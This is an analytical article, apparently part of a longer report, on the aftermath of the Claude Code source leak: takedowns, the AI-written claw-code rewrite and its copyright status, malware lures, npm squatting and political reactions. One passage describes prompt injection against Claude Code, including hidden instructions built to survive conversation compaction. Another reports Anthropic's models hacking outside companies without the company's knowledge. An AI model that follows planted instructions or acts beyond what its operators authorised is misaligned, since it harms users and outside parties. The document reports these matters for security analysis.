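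GitHub is more careful with complaints that a project circumvents technical copy protection. Legal and technical experts examine these claims, and GitHub leaves the project online if they can't tell whether the claim is valid. For forks, it does no investigation of its own. Reviewing thousands of forks by hand would be slow, and the delay could expose GitHub to damages, but checking who owns the repository at the top of a network would take seconds.

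Jenkins sees a wider problem in the law itself, because hosts remove material on the basis of an allegation, without a court's involvement. GitHub received 2,661 takedown notices in 2025, which affected about 47,000 repositories, or almost 18 per notice. Jenkins mentions a proposal from developers that claimants pay a refundable deposit. A deposit might discourage careless notices from small firms, but it would hardly have stopped a company trying to contain the leak of a product worth billions of dollars a year.

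GitHub was still using the rule for large networks in November 2026. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* describes a notice about a program that unlocks paid features in Wand, an app for modifying video games. The claimant listed four files and added the usual sentence about the forks. GitHub processed the notice against about 102,000 repositories, by far the largest takedown that Van der Sar could find. The previous record, from August 2025, was 9,225 repositories, fairly close to the 8,100 in the Claude Code takedown.

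The program's developer, whose code had prompted the complaint, deleted the four files and kept the original repository online, but at least some of the older forks stayed disabled.

The rule makes more sense when almost every fork is a copy of the disputed material. In the same month, the game publisher Take-Two targeted Leonida, an unofficial project to run Grand Theft Auto VI on PCs, after somebody had distributed stolen game files. Output Lag's *GTA 6’s unofficial PC port lasted three days* (2026) reports that GitHub disabled all 3,007 repositories in Leonida's network three days after the project went online. Leonida was so new that most of its forks were probably near-identical to the original. The network around Anthropic's public repository was older and more varied, and people had forked the repository for many reasons unrelated to the leak.

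### What the removal achieved

The takedown removed the best-known exact copy and the 96 forks on Anthropic's list. PiunikaWeb reported that the original files were harder to find by 1 April. The takedown may also have deterred companies and cautious researchers from hosting or reusing the code, because it made clear that Anthropic objected.

Anthropic may have had another legal reason to act. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, which Anthropic would have struggled to show if it had left the mirrors alone. Even so, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that anything in the code was still secret after thousands of people had downloaded it.

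The takedown failed to get the code back because copies survived on other hosts and in private hands. Within days, people who had read the code had also publicly described Undercover Mode, the decoy tools and the list of unreleased features, and Anthropic could not use copyright to remove descriptions of how its program worked.

Virtual Uncle went further and claimed that the takedowns were making things worse, with every removal producing three new forks. No count supports that ratio. Forks multiplied during those days, but most of the large totals were for Jin's repository, which was attracting attention anyway. Disabling public forks did bring Anthropic a second round of bad publicity, and it led developers who had nothing to do with the leak to criticize how the company handled it.

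The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reported a different limit on the takedown: a programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other languages. Anthropic's notice targeted copies of its own files, and the rewrite stayed up. When Jenkins wrote about the case on 30 April, claw-code was still on GitHub.

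## The claw-code rewrite

Sigrid Jin, the Korean developer whose GitHub repository had initially held a copy of the leaked source, published claw-code on the day of the leak. It started in Python and moved to Rust about a day later. Supporters called it a clean-room rewrite that Anthropic couldn't legally challenge, but both Jin and the AI tool that wrote the Python version for him had studied the original.

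### A port before sunrise

Jin was already known as one of the heaviest users of Claude Code. Ten days before the leak, the Wall Street Journal reported that he had used 25 billion Claude Code tokens the previous year, when usage limits were looser. In February he had flown to San Francisco for the tool's first birthday party. He told the newspaper that OpenAI's Codex was better at reasoning, while Claude Code produced cleaner code.

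He described the rewrite in the project's README (Claw Code, 2026). He woke at 4 a.m. on 31 March to a flood of notifications. His girlfriend in Korea was worried that Anthropic might take legal action just because he had the code on his machine. So he "ported the core features to Python from scratch" and published the result before dawn.

Jin didn't give a time zone, but the US west coast fits best. Chaofan Shou's post went up at 1:23 a.m. there, more than two and a half hours before 4 a.m., so the news had time to spread. In Korea, 4 a.m. on 31 March came 13 hours before the post. On the west coast, Jin would have had less than three hours from 4 a.m. until sunrise. *the end of Claude Code*, a short summary of the episode, says the Python rewrite took about two hours.

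Jin worked that fast because Codex wrote the code. He controlled it through oh-my-codex, a tool by the developer Yeachan Heo that coordinates several Codex agents. One mode has agents review the work in parallel, and another keeps an agent working in a loop until the result passes its checks. According to Jin, oh-my-codex ran the whole session, from reading the structure of the original harness to producing a Python program with tests. wshoffner.dev guessed instead that he had "almost certainly" used Claude to rewrite Claude Code.

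The early Python version fell far short of replacing Claude Code. Two of the eight files in its main folder held information about the original's commands and tools, and the main program printed summaries of the port's progress. A user could also list the modules, run the tests and compare the port with the original. None of the commands in the README gave an AI model a programming task. Jin acknowledged that the Python code was not yet a full equivalent. Natural 20 nevertheless told its readers that he had rewritten Claude Code before sunrise.

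### The move to Rust

The Rust version was the first that looked like a usable coding agent, with its own code for connecting to models, running tools, tracking sessions and loading plugins. Rust is a fast programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Jin and Heo worked on the project together, and on 1 April the README described a planned Rust port as the "definitive version". Natural 20 reports that they merged it and released version 0.1.0 the same day.

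AI wrote most of this version too, but the credits don't make clear which tool did what. One README in Claw Code credits the "entire Rust port" to Sisyphus, an agent in Yeongyu Kim's oh-my-opencode, which directs agents from the independent coding tool OpenCode. Further down, it credits oh-my-codex with the architecture and initial structure. The two tools probably shared the work, and their makers each had a reason to want the credit.

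The project later moved from Jin's instructkr account to one called ultraworkers. There's AI For That's *Rewriting Project Claw Code* preserves a notice that the owners had temporarily locked the repository during the transfer and were working in a second one. By then the Python port was secondary. An April version of the README no longer included Jin's 4 a.m. story. It named Heo and friends such as Kim as the people behind the project and described the maintainers as "lobsters/claws", the project's name for its automated agents. The stated purpose was to prove that agents could build a coding harness in public while people only set the direction.

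### The star record

In the README, Jin called the project the fastest in history to pass 50,000 stars. Claw Times (2026) covered the project's press release, and Star History's *ultraworkers/claw-code* (2026) tracks its popularity on GitHub.

| Stars | When | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Two hours after publication | Claw Code |
| 72,000 | The first days | Claw Times |
| 100,000 | Within 24 hours | Natural 20 |
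| More than 136,000 | Within 48 hours | Natural 20 |
| 161,396 | During the change of owner | There's An AI For That |
| 191,900 | 19 May | Star History |

Claw Times complained that the project had used three different star counts in one week (50,000, 72,000 and 100,000). All three could be correct, because the count was rising by thousands an hour and nobody had updated the older texts. The phrase "two hours after publication" is a bigger problem, because the repository held the leaked source before the rewrite, and a repository keeps its stars when its contents change. Some of the 50,000 people who starred it were probably bookmarking Anthropic's code.

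According to the press release, claw-code had 72,600 forks and 72,000 stars. Most popular projects have far more stars than forks, because a star takes one click and a fork is only useful to someone who wants a copy. Claw Times took the forks as a sign of demand for an open coding harness. A simpler explanation is that many people wanted to save a copy before Anthropic took legal action.

GitHub names a different project, OpenClaw, as the fastest-growing in its history. OpenClaw is the personal assistant that Liu and colleagues compared with Claude Code. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports about 388,000 stars by 26 August, nine months after the project began. GitHub doesn't explain how it measures growth, so both claims may be true. Claw-code may well have reached 100,000 stars sooner, while OpenClaw kept growing and ended up with twice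 as many stars as claw-code. OpenClaw had 81,000 forks, compared with roughly 110,000 for claw-code in May.

By mid-May claw-code had almost stopped growing. It gained 89 stars in the week to 19 May, less than 0.05% of its total, although it still ranked 23rd on GitHub. Work on the code continued, with 11 updates that week. A project that people were adopting for daily use would normally keep attracting new users after the news died down.

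HKU's *Claude's code* (2026), a press summary on a University of Hong Kong website, calls the rewrite GitHub's "fastest-ever downloaded repository", but Jin claimed the record for stars. People can buy stars, and *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) identified 18,617 repositories with signs of fake star campaigns, involving about 301,000 accounts. That study predates claw-code, and there is no evidence that anyone bought stars for the rewrite. The publicity around the leak is enough to explain the surge in stars.

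### How well it worked

In *I Tested the Fastest-Growing GitHub Repo Ever*, Jim L tried claw-code alongside Claude Code on three of his own projects about a week after the leak. Both tools fixed a simple bug, claw-code in 47 seconds and Claude Code in 30. When he asked for a new user setting that required changes to five files, claw-code got four right and missed the test file, while Claude Code got all five.

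The third task was to separate the payment code from a 2,000-line program. Claw-code got stuck trying to import a module it hadn't created yet. It succeeded after three restarts but took about eight times as long as Claude Code. Jim L also found that it crashed when several agents worked on a complex task, and that it couldn't undo bad edits. In long sessions it cut off the earlier text instead of summarizing it, so it lost track of what had happened.

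The test is small, and he doesn't say which model he used for the timed tasks. If claw-code was running a weaker model than Claude Code, some of the gap came from the model rather than the harness. He also calls the program version 0.3, although the project had only just released 0.1.0. The pattern is still believable, because a basic agent loop can fix a missing check but needs much more supporting code to recover when a long task goes wrong. Jin and Heo had had the least time to reproduce that part of Claude Code.

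Claw-code's one clear advantage was that it worked with models from different companies. Jim L ran it with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Qwen model on his own computer. He recommended it to people who wanted to learn how coding agents work, but advised anyone who needed a reliable tool to use Claude Code, Cursor or Codex.

By July the project was tidier but still awkward to install. The README from that time describes the Rust program as the official version and the Python code as a companion for reference and checking. Users had to build the program from source, since the claw-code package in Rust's public registry was an abandoned stub that only printed a message about a new name. Users also had to pay for model access through an API key, because claw-code did not support logging in with a Claude subscription.

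### What a clean room requires

A clean-room rewrite reproduces what a program does without copying its code. One team studies the original and writes a specification of its functions. Lawyers often check the specification and remove anything that repeats the original code. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes the new program from the specification alone. Both teams keep records so the company can later show a court where everything came from.

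A 1992 US appeals court ruling, *Computer Associates v. Altai*, shows why companies go to this trouble. A programmer at Altai had copied about 30% of a new program from the code of his former employer, Computer Associates. When Altai's managers found out, they locked the code away and had eight programmers who had not worked on the first version rewrite the program, with the original programmer kept out completely. Altai had to pay damages for the first version, but the court found that the second did not infringe.

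According to *the end of Claude Code*, Jin used AI as both teams. That could work in principle if one agent wrote a specification and a second agent wrote the program without access to the source or the first agent's session. But Jin did not separate the two jobs. He described a single session that went from reading the original to producing the Python code, and he mentioned no specification.

The developers also kept a local copy of the leaked files, which they left out of the repository. A command in the README ran a "parity audit" that compared the port with this copy, a check that required access to the original. Jin reported that the port now mirrored the original's top-level files, subsystem names, and lists of commands and tools.

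The project used the term "clean-room" loosely. On 1 April, Heo changed the documents to describe the Rust version as a clean-room implementation and, in the words of his note in Claw Code, "not a direct port or copy". The README he was editing still had a section called "Rust Port" and listed "naming/branding cleanup" among the project's "cleanroom passes". Somebody seems to have done the cleanup with an automatic search and replace, because it also changed the quotation from the Wall Street Journal. According to the altered README, Jin had used 25 billion "Claw Code" tokens in a year when claw-code didn't exist.

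But copyright law doesn't require a clean room. The maintainer of chardet, a Python library, made this point in March after he rewrote the library with Claude and released it under a more permissive license. In an exchange that Willison reproduces, he admitted that he knew the old code well but called the clean-room method "a means to an end, not the end itself". He argued that what mattered was the new code's independence from the old, which he said he could show by comparing the two. Zoë Kooyman of the Free Software Foundation disagreed, saying there is nothing clean about a rewrite by a model that has already taken in the code.

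The maintainer was right about the law, because a court would look at what the new program had copied, regardless of how it was written. Jin could still win without a clean room, but he gave up the easiest way to prove that any similarities did not come from copying.

### Whether the rewrite is a derivative work

Section 106 of the US Copyright Act gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to prepare derivative works. Section 101 defines these to include "a translation" and any other form in which someone has "recast, transformed, or adapted" a work. But section 102(b) excludes ideas, processes, systems and methods of operation from protection. Software contains a lot of both expression and ideas, so whether a person or an AI did the translating, a court would have to decide if claw-code took Anthropic's expression or only its ideas.

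Anthropic could argue that Jin translated its program. He called his work a port, had the source in front of him, and measured his progress by how closely the port matched it. Someone who translates a novel replaces every word but still needs the copyright holder's permission. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to software in *Whelan v. Jaslow* in 1986. It found that a program for dental laboratories infringed an earlier one written in a different programming language because the two shared a detailed structure.

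Jin's best answer is that later courts have protected much less of a program. In *Altai*, the judges thought *Whelan* protected too much and set out a stricter test, which many other courts have adopted. A court first breaks the original program down into levels, from its overall purpose to its individual lines. It then removes everything that copyright doesn't protect, including ideas, choices that efficiency dictates and features that other software requires, and compares only what is left. The second step would probably remove the agent loop and the idea of a permission check for each tool. In *Lotus v. Borland* in 1995, another appeals court even held that a spreadsheet program's menu of commands was a method of operation that a competitor could copy.

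The early Python version therefore looks fairly safe, because it consisted largely of names and lists. The Rust version is harder to judge because it reproduced much more of the behavior, and an AI with access to the TypeScript files could have copied the detailed organization of a function without anyone noticing. Only a close comparison of the two programs would show whether this happened. Anthropic's instructions to the model are a particular risk for any rewrite because they are in English, so a programmer moving to Rust has no technical reason to reword them.

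Gergely Orosz was more certain. In a post that IBTimes UK reproduces, he wrote on 31 March that the Python rewrite "violates no copyright & cannot be taken down!" The first claim may be right, but he couldn't have checked it within hours. The second is wrong in practice, because a valid notice from Anthropic would probably have taken the project offline at least until Jin filed a counter notice. Jenkins adds that disclaimers have no effect on takedown notices, so the README's disclaimer of any ownership of the original didn't help.

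Jenkins also mentions section 117 of the Copyright Act in connection with interoperability. That section lets the owner of a copy of a program adapt it when adapting it is an essential step in running it on a machine. But the owner needs the copyright holder's permission to pass on the adapted version, so the section would hardly cover publishing it on GitHub.

Jin's original upload of the leaked files is a separate and simpler matter, because it was an exact copy and replacing the files later doesn't undo the publication. His use of the files to study the program is more debatable. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), an appeals court allowed a company to copy a program to understand its unprotected parts when there was no other way. The same year, in *Atari v. Nintendo*, a different court held that fair use requires an authorized copy, and refused Atari that defense because it had obtained Nintendo's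 source code from the Copyright Office under false pretenses. Jin hadn't deceived anyone, and Anthropic had published the file itself, but Anthropic hadn't meant to authorize its use.

### Who owns code that an AI wrote

The second legal question is whether Anthropic owned the code. US copyright requires a human author, and Boris Cherny had said publicly that Claude wrote all of his contributions. wshoffner.dev, who isn't a lawyer, makes the strongest case against Anthropic, arguing that copyright protects the specific code rather than the design. People at the company designed Claude Code, but by Anthropic's own account, Claude wrote most of the code.

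In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office doubted that prompts alone make a user the author of an AI's output, which gives this argument some support. An engineer who tells Claude to add a feature and accepts the code it writes might hold no copyright in that code.

wshoffner.dev goes too far, though, in writing that the courts have already answered the question. *Thaler v. Perlmutter* left it open. Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the only author of a picture, and the court didn't consider his argument that he was the author himself because he had raised it too late.

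Anthropic could also point to what its programmers did besides prompting. The Copyright Office accepts that a person can hold copyright in the parts they wrote, their creative changes to AI output, and their creative selection or arrangement of it. If the company's estimate that Claude writes 90% of the code applies to the leaked files, people wrote about 51,000 of the 512,000 lines. They presumably also rejected, edited and reorganized much of what Claude produced. A court would have trouble finding that no person contributed anything original to a program of that size.

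Anthropic therefore probably has a copyright in Claude Code, but with large gaps. That is enough against the mirrors, which copied everything, including the parts people wrote. It would be much less useful against claw-code, because Anthropic would have to show that the rewrite took expression written by a person, and the leaked files don't record who wrote what.

The same argument also weakens claw-code's position. wshoffner.dev writes that the new code "belongs to whoever wrote it", but Codex and other agents wrote it. If AI output has no owner, nobody owns most of claw-code either. Star History lists the project under the MIT license, which lets anyone reuse the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. The developers might not be able to enforce even that condition, and Anthropic could copy the code back. The lack of copyright wouldn't protect the developers from a lawsuit, because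 a work can infringe someone else's copyright without having its own.

### Why Anthropic left it alone

Anthropic has taken no known legal action against claw-code. The takedown did not affect the project, although Schechner (2026), in *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent*, wrote that it had removed "adaptations" as well as copies. In its own notice, the project attributed the repository's temporary lock in April to the change of owner, though the lock could have looked like a takedown. The repository was still public in July.

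The company hasn't explained why. It may have decided that it would lose in court, or that another round of takedowns would do more harm through lost goodwill than claw-code could do through lost customers. People who used claw-code with Claude still paid Anthropic for the model. A lawsuit would also have required Anthropic to identify which parts of Claude Code its employees had written, after it had advertised the program as mostly Claude's work. US law requires the owner of an American work to apply to register it before suing, and the Copyright Office expects applicants to identify any substantial AI-generated parts and exclude them from the claim.

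## Security warnings and fake copies of the code

Criminals also used the leak to spread malware disguised as a copy of the code. Security companies reported the first case within days, and researchers separately warned about npm packages with suspicious names. Many posts confused these threats with the attack on the JavaScript library axios, which had ended before news of the leak broke.

### The fake repositories

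The security company Zscaler found a GitHub repository whose operator presented it as the leaked source. The operator correctly explained in the README how the source map had exposed the code, then claimed to have rebuilt it into a working program with "unlocked" business features and no message limits. The repository appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code". Help Net Security's *Claude Code source code leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) covered the finding on 3 April.

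The promise of no message limits was well timed, since paying customers had been complaining about limits for days. It was almost certainly false, because the model runs on Anthropic's servers and a modified program on the customer's computer can't change what those servers allow. The download was a Windows program, whereas the real leak consisted of text files that anyone could read without running anything.

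Running the program installed two pieces of malware, Vidar and GhostSocks. Vidar steals saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and session tokens, which can let a thief into an account without the password. GhostSocks lets criminals send their internet traffic through the victim's computer, so the traffic appears to come from the victim. According to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, the installer posed as a graphics driver update, switched off parts of Windows' virus protection and quit if it detected that it was on a security researcher's test machine.

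Trend Micro, another security company, concluded that the same people had probably been running this operation since February, using the names of more than 25 products, including GitHub Copilot, a voice changer and a tool for unlocking iPhones. It found 38 differently named archives containing essentially the same malware. "Threat actors did not need the source code itself," the company wrote. "They needed the hype." They already had everything else ready, and timestamps in the company's follow-up, *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* (2026), show that they uploaded the first fake Claude Code archive on 31 March, about 13 hours after Chaofan Shou's post.

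The known reach of the fake copies was small compared with that of the genuine ones. On 7 April the main fake repository had 838 stars, 1,060 forks and 533 downloads of its current archive. The true download total is higher because the operator had replaced two earlier archives, whose counts were lost. But some of the downloaders were probably security researchers, and others probably never opened the file. Neither Zscaler nor Trend Micro named a victim.

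Fake copies also seem to have been rare. Trend Micro checked 104 repositories created with related keywords within a week of the leak and confirmed that two were malicious. Zscaler had found the same two and attributed both to one operator. GitHub blocked the operator's first account, but by 7 April the operator was using another and had added a third piece of malware, PureLog Stealer.

### The suspicious npm packages

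The alarm over npm packages was probably mistaken. The leaked source relied on several modules that Anthropic had never published. Anyone who tried to compile it would get an error about a missing package, and might then try to install a package with that name from npm. An attacker who had registered the name first could send them malware, a method called dependency confusion.

On 1 April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that a user called pacifier136 had registered two of the names with a disposable email address. The security researcher Clément Dumas had spotted them and asked npm to take them down. The Hacker News listed five such packages. All were empty, but Dumas warned that in such attacks someone usually takes a name, waits for people to install the package and then adds malware in an update.

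By 3 April, The Hacker News had added that Anthropic appeared to have reserved the names to keep attackers from using them. Registry data supports this. DepScope's *color-diff-napi* (2026) and *modifiers-napi* (2026) show that the two packages were published 20 seconds apart on 31 March, less than seven hours after Shou's post, both with the description "This package name has been reserved." Each had 13 maintainers, which suggests an organization, and neither had been updated by June. Ecosyste.ms' *image-processor-napi* gives the same description for a third package. The disposable email address is odd for a company, though someone in a hurry might have used one.

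The precaution was worthwhile, whoever took it, because npm was still recording about 2,000 downloads a week of color-diff-napi in June. Many of these may be automated, but an attacker who owned the name could have reached at least some developers.

The correction spread less widely than the warning. Xygeni's *FauxCode When Your Reverse-Engineered Claude Code Quietly Routes Through the Attacker* still attributes the reserved names to attackers. But Xygeni, also a security company, did find a real threat on npm, where some packages offered a "reverse-engineered" Claude Code that secretly sent traffic between the developer and the AI model through an attacker's server. These packages are harder to notice than an empty package or a fake installer because the tool works.

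### The attack on axios

axios is a library that JavaScript programs use to send and receive data over the internet. Trend Micro puts its downloads at more than 100 million a week. From 00:21 to 03:29 UTC on 31 March, npm offered versions of axios that installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the victim's computer.

The attackers got in through the library's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. According to his account, quoted on the Openwall security mailing list (2026), they used a fake Slack workspace and an online meeting to get malware onto his computer, then published the malicious versions with his npm login. Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* attributes the attack to UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea.

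The attack can't have been a response to the leak. Endor Labs traces the preparations to 05:57 UTC on 30 March, more than 26 hours before Shou's post, when the attackers published a decoy package. WSO2's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Compromise* says the malicious versions went offline at 03:15, while the durations in Endor Labs' timeline suggest about 03:50. Both times are more than four hours before the post. gentic.news was therefore wrong to write that the attacker had "exploited the confusion around the leak".

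People probably merged the two events because both involved npm on the same day and Claude Code uses axios, so many of the same developers needed to hear about both. Zscaler and TechSpot covered them together but called the attack separate, a detail that people could easily leave out when condensing an article into a post. Zscaler also described the coincidence as "a perfect storm" for anyone who updated Claude Code through npm that day. The shared name may have added to the confusion, because the news outlet Axios was reporting on the leak.

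The Hacker News warned that people who had installed or updated Claude Code through npm during those three hours might have received the trojan. The warning was sensible, but the risk was probably low because Anthropic merges outside libraries into Claude Code before each release. A customer would normally get the copy of axios already inside the program rather than the version then on npm. People who compiled the leaked source had to download axios separately, but by then npm had removed the malicious versions. None of these reports identifies a Claude Code user who was infected.

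### Roy Paz and the release process

Roy Paz of LayerX Security criticized Anthropic's release process. He told Nolan that large companies usually have several checks before a release, "like a vault requiring several keys to open", but that Anthropic didn't seem to, so a single wrong setting or click was enough to expose everything. He also thought somebody had bypassed the normal safeguards, which Anthropic denied.

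Paz's claims about a shortcut and missing checks don't fit together well, because there is little to bypass if the checks don't exist. Anthropic addressed only the shortcut in its reply. Even a simple automatic check on the package's size could have caught the source map.

### Whether published code helps attackers or auditors

Paz worried that sophisticated attackers might use details in the code about Anthropic's internal systems to work around its safeguards, and was less concerned about outsiders reaching the company's models directly. Other security companies were more concerned about customers. Claude Code reads files that strangers may have written, and an attacker can hide instructions in them for the model to follow, a technique called prompt injection. Trend Micro called the source a blueprint for such attacks because it shows how Anthropic words and orders its safety instructions.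 Straiker, an AI security company quoted by The Hacker News, warned that attackers could now design hidden instructions that remain after Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

Auditors can use the same information to find weaknesses and report them. Within days of the leak, the security company Adversa AI reported a critical flaw in Claude Code's safety checks, according to pete-builds (2026). Trend Micro cited what was apparently the same report as a sign that the danger was already real. But the report supports the case for auditors at least as well, because a security company found the flaw and made it public. Whether customers ended up safer depends on whether Anthropic fixed the flaw before anyone used it against them.

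Attackers probably had the advantage at first. Criminals don't care about Anthropic's copyright, while an honest researcher might hesitate to work from leaked files, and Zscaler advised people not to download them. The advantage shrank over time because Anthropic was releasing several versions a week, so the leaked copy soon went out of date. Neither side needed the leak to find flaws. Zscaler mentions two serious ones that were already known, though it expected the source to make them easier to exploit.

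The documented harm came from publicity about the leak. Neither Zscaler nor Trend Micro described an attack that exploited a weakness found in the leaked source. Both sell protection against the dangers they describe, and Trend Micro used its report to promote a planned product for supervising AI agents. Their evidence about the fake repositories is detailed and easy to check, but their warnings about future attacks are predictions.

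### Josh Gottheimer's letter

On 2 April, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who works on AI and cybersecurity, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios obtained the letter first and reported on it in *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). Gottheimer backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon and criticized the Trump administration for barring Claude from government contracts. He then called Claude "a critical part of our national security operations" and warned that the country would lose its competitive edge if somebody replicated it.

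Gottheimer asked about Claude's capabilities, the risk of malicious use and how vulnerable the company was to further outside attacks. He also asked why Anthropic had rolled back some of its internal safety protocols. *House Democrat pushes Anthropic on safety protocols, source code leak*, a news summary, links this question to a change in February, when Anthropic narrowed a pledge to pause model development if safety fell behind. He was also worried about Chinese hackers and about distillation by Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

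This leak didn't justify his fear that someone could replicate Claude, because the harness doesn't include the model. The concern about distillation was more relevant, since the leaked code revealed the decoy tools Anthropic had built to make distillation harder. The February pledge had nothing to do with the leak.

Anthropic is not known to have answered the letter publicly. The statement Axios printed with the story dates from 31 March, before the letter. On 18 May, Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office praised Anthropic in *RELEASE* (2026) for responding to his later letter about Project Glasswing, which gave roughly forty companies access to the Mythos model to look for security flaws. Gottheimer had objected that Anthropic's confidentiality agreements stopped these companies from warning others about what they found, and Anthropic loosened the terms.

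### Anthropic's reputation for safety

Axios treated the leak as another reason to doubt how well Anthropic, which markets itself on safety, protects its own operations. Many people were less careful and took the leak to show that Anthropic's AI was unsafe. Model safety is about how a model behaves and whether people can use it to do serious harm. The missing exclusion rule in the npm package was a failure of release security, a company's control over what it publishes, and didn't change how Claude responds to requests.

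The two do overlap in the harness's checks on what Claude may do. Zscaler lists "safety pipelines" among what did not leak, while Trend Micro says the code revealed Anthropic's internal safety classifiers. Both could be right if Zscaler meant the systems on Anthropic's servers and Trend Micro meant the checks built into Claude Code. The leak let outsiders study those checks but didn't disable them.

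The critics have a better argument about trust. Anthropic says its models can find unknown software flaws on their own, so a thief who stole the models' weights could do a lot of damage. Guarding the weights takes the same kind of routine care that failed here, and Anthropic had already exposed Claude Code's source once before. Still, a company can guard its weights far more strictly than a program it sends to every customer, so the leak, though fair evidence of careless releases, is only weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects the weights.

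A later case is more relevant to model safety. In August, Rep. Greg Casar's office announced in *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026) that he and other members of Congress had written to Amodei about three incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked outside companies without Anthropic's knowledge. They complained that the company had disclosed some information but not the logs.

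## The interview story about open source

On the day of the leak, people also began sharing an older story about a job interview at Anthropic. An anonymous candidate had written on a forum that a recruiter reacted badly to a remark in favor of sharing software tools, and that the company later turned them down. The fullest public version is in *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’ Anthropic Hiring Sparks ‘Culture Bias’ Row Online*, from the Indian news outlet Republic World.

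### What the candidate described

The candidate described an interview that began as an ordinary technical conversation about past projects, infrastructure work and problem-solving, then turned to open-source software and the philosophy of AI. In the interview, the candidate said that improvements to infrastructure and tooling should ideally benefit developers in general, not just one company. They considered this a fairly neutral view, and plenty of programmers would agree, since most software depends on tools that other people have shared.

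The recruiter reacted more strongly than the candidate expected. The candidate came away with the impression that Anthropic sees itself as one of the few organizations dealing seriously with the long-term risks of AI, and that the recruiter may have wanted them to agree. "I was genuinely culture/value shocked," the candidate wrote. The conversation felt to them more like a test of opinions than of skills. Anthropic eventually rejected them and, in its feedback, reportedly asked them to "reflect" and consider reconnecting in the future.

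Republic World quotes very little of the post and paraphrases the remark that supposedly caused the trouble. The paraphrase could describe either a general wish for tools to help everyone or a demand that Anthropic publish its training software. A recruiter would probably react very differently to those two remarks.

### Where the story came from

Republic World says only that the post came from a developer forum. The most likely original is *Anthropic HR Screen Interview Experience for Software Engineer Role*, a thread on 1Point3Acres, a site where many Chinese-speaking engineers in North America share interview experiences. The thread's public summary describes a first interview for a job in pretraining infrastructure, the computer systems used for a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. The conversation covered open source and concerns about AI safety. The type of interview,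 the infrastructure work and both topics match the story.

The match is still an inference, because the summary is one undated sentence that doesn't mention a strong reaction or a rejection. If the thread is the original, it is older than the leak, but it is unclear by how much. Republic World's article has no visible date either, but it refers to reports of the leak "today", so it probably appeared on 31 March or 1 April. The article doesn't identify any of the posts that revived the story or say how many people saw them, so the revival may have been much smaller than the word "row" suggests. There is no figure to compare with the tens of millions of views for Chaofan Shou's post.

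Exponent, a company that helps people prepare for interviews, describes Anthropic's recruiter screen (the first interview, before the technical rounds) as a 15-minute call about the candidate's background and interest in the company. That leaves little time for the reported discussion of past projects, problem-solving and the philosophy of AI. But the calls vary in length. An anonymous reviewer on Glassdoor, an employer review site, had a 30-minute call in May 2026. Republic World may also have made the conversation sound more technical than it was.

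### What one rejection can show

Republic World reported that some people argued companies building advanced AI increasingly hire for agreement on safety and control as well as technical ability. Others replied that one interview can't define a company's whole hiring culture, and that conversations about AI ethics are now standard in the industry. Anthropic had not responded to the candidate's claims.

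Both sides had a point. Later reporting showed that Anthropic does consider what candidates believe, but one interview is little evidence of how it uses that information. The headline's claim that backing open source gets people rejected is harder to support.

The account is anonymous and gives only one side of a private conversation. Even if every detail is accurate, the remark may not have caused the rejection. Anthropic may have had a stronger applicant or doubts about the candidate's experience. The recruiter may also have objected to how the candidate argued rather than to the opinion itself.

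The request to "reflect" is the best evidence for the candidate's interpretation, because a company that had simply found a better engineer would have little reason to ask for it. But it isn't clear what the candidate was supposed to reflect on. It could have been open source, the risks of AI, or whether they wanted to work at Anthropic.

It is also slightly surprising that they got any feedback. Anthropic tells applicants on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that it can't give feedback on interviews, and invites them to apply again after 12 months, or sooner if their experience or skills change materially. The recruiter may have ignored this policy, or may have put the standard invitation to reapply in more personal words. The policy may also have been different at the time.

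Other candidates describe very different first calls with Anthropic. The Glassdoor reviewer from May 2026 found the recruiter "warm and lovely". Another, who interviewed in November 2025, said the recruiter arrived late, spent 15 minutes explaining the job over a bad connection and then stopped replying. That candidate eventually received an automatic rejection with no feedback. A second 1point3acres thread, *Anthropic HR Screening Experience*, describes a first call that focused heavily on AI safety. These accounts are also anonymous, but they suggest that the call depends heavily on the recruiter, so one recruiter's reaction may not reflect company policy.

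Anthropic's instructions to applicants are better evidence of how it views open source. On its careers page, the company tells people who have contributed to open source to put that at the top of their resume. It gave similar advice in July 2025, on an earlier version of the page called *Join the team*, so the advice didn't originate as a response to the criticism. A company that wanted to keep out supporters of open source probably wouldn't ask them to identify themselves. Still, Anthropic could value open-source work as proof of ability but react coolly to an applicant who thinks the company's own tools should be public.

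The programmer Robin Grell had a better-documented complaint. He maintains enigo, an open-source library that lets a program move the mouse and type on the keyboard. *The opensource code that powers Claude's computer control* reports that an unreleased feature of Anthropic's Claude Desktop app relied on it. Grell applied for a job that would have involved his library, and Anthropic's hiring system rejected him automatically, apparently before anyone looked at the application. His blog post about it reached the front page of Hacker News.

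Grell used his own name, and the company did use his library. It is embarrassing for a company to benefit from a volunteer's work and not give him an interview. But if nobody read his application, the company can't have rejected him for his views. His case supports a complaint about careless hiring better than a complaint that the company tests applicants' beliefs.

### The culture interview

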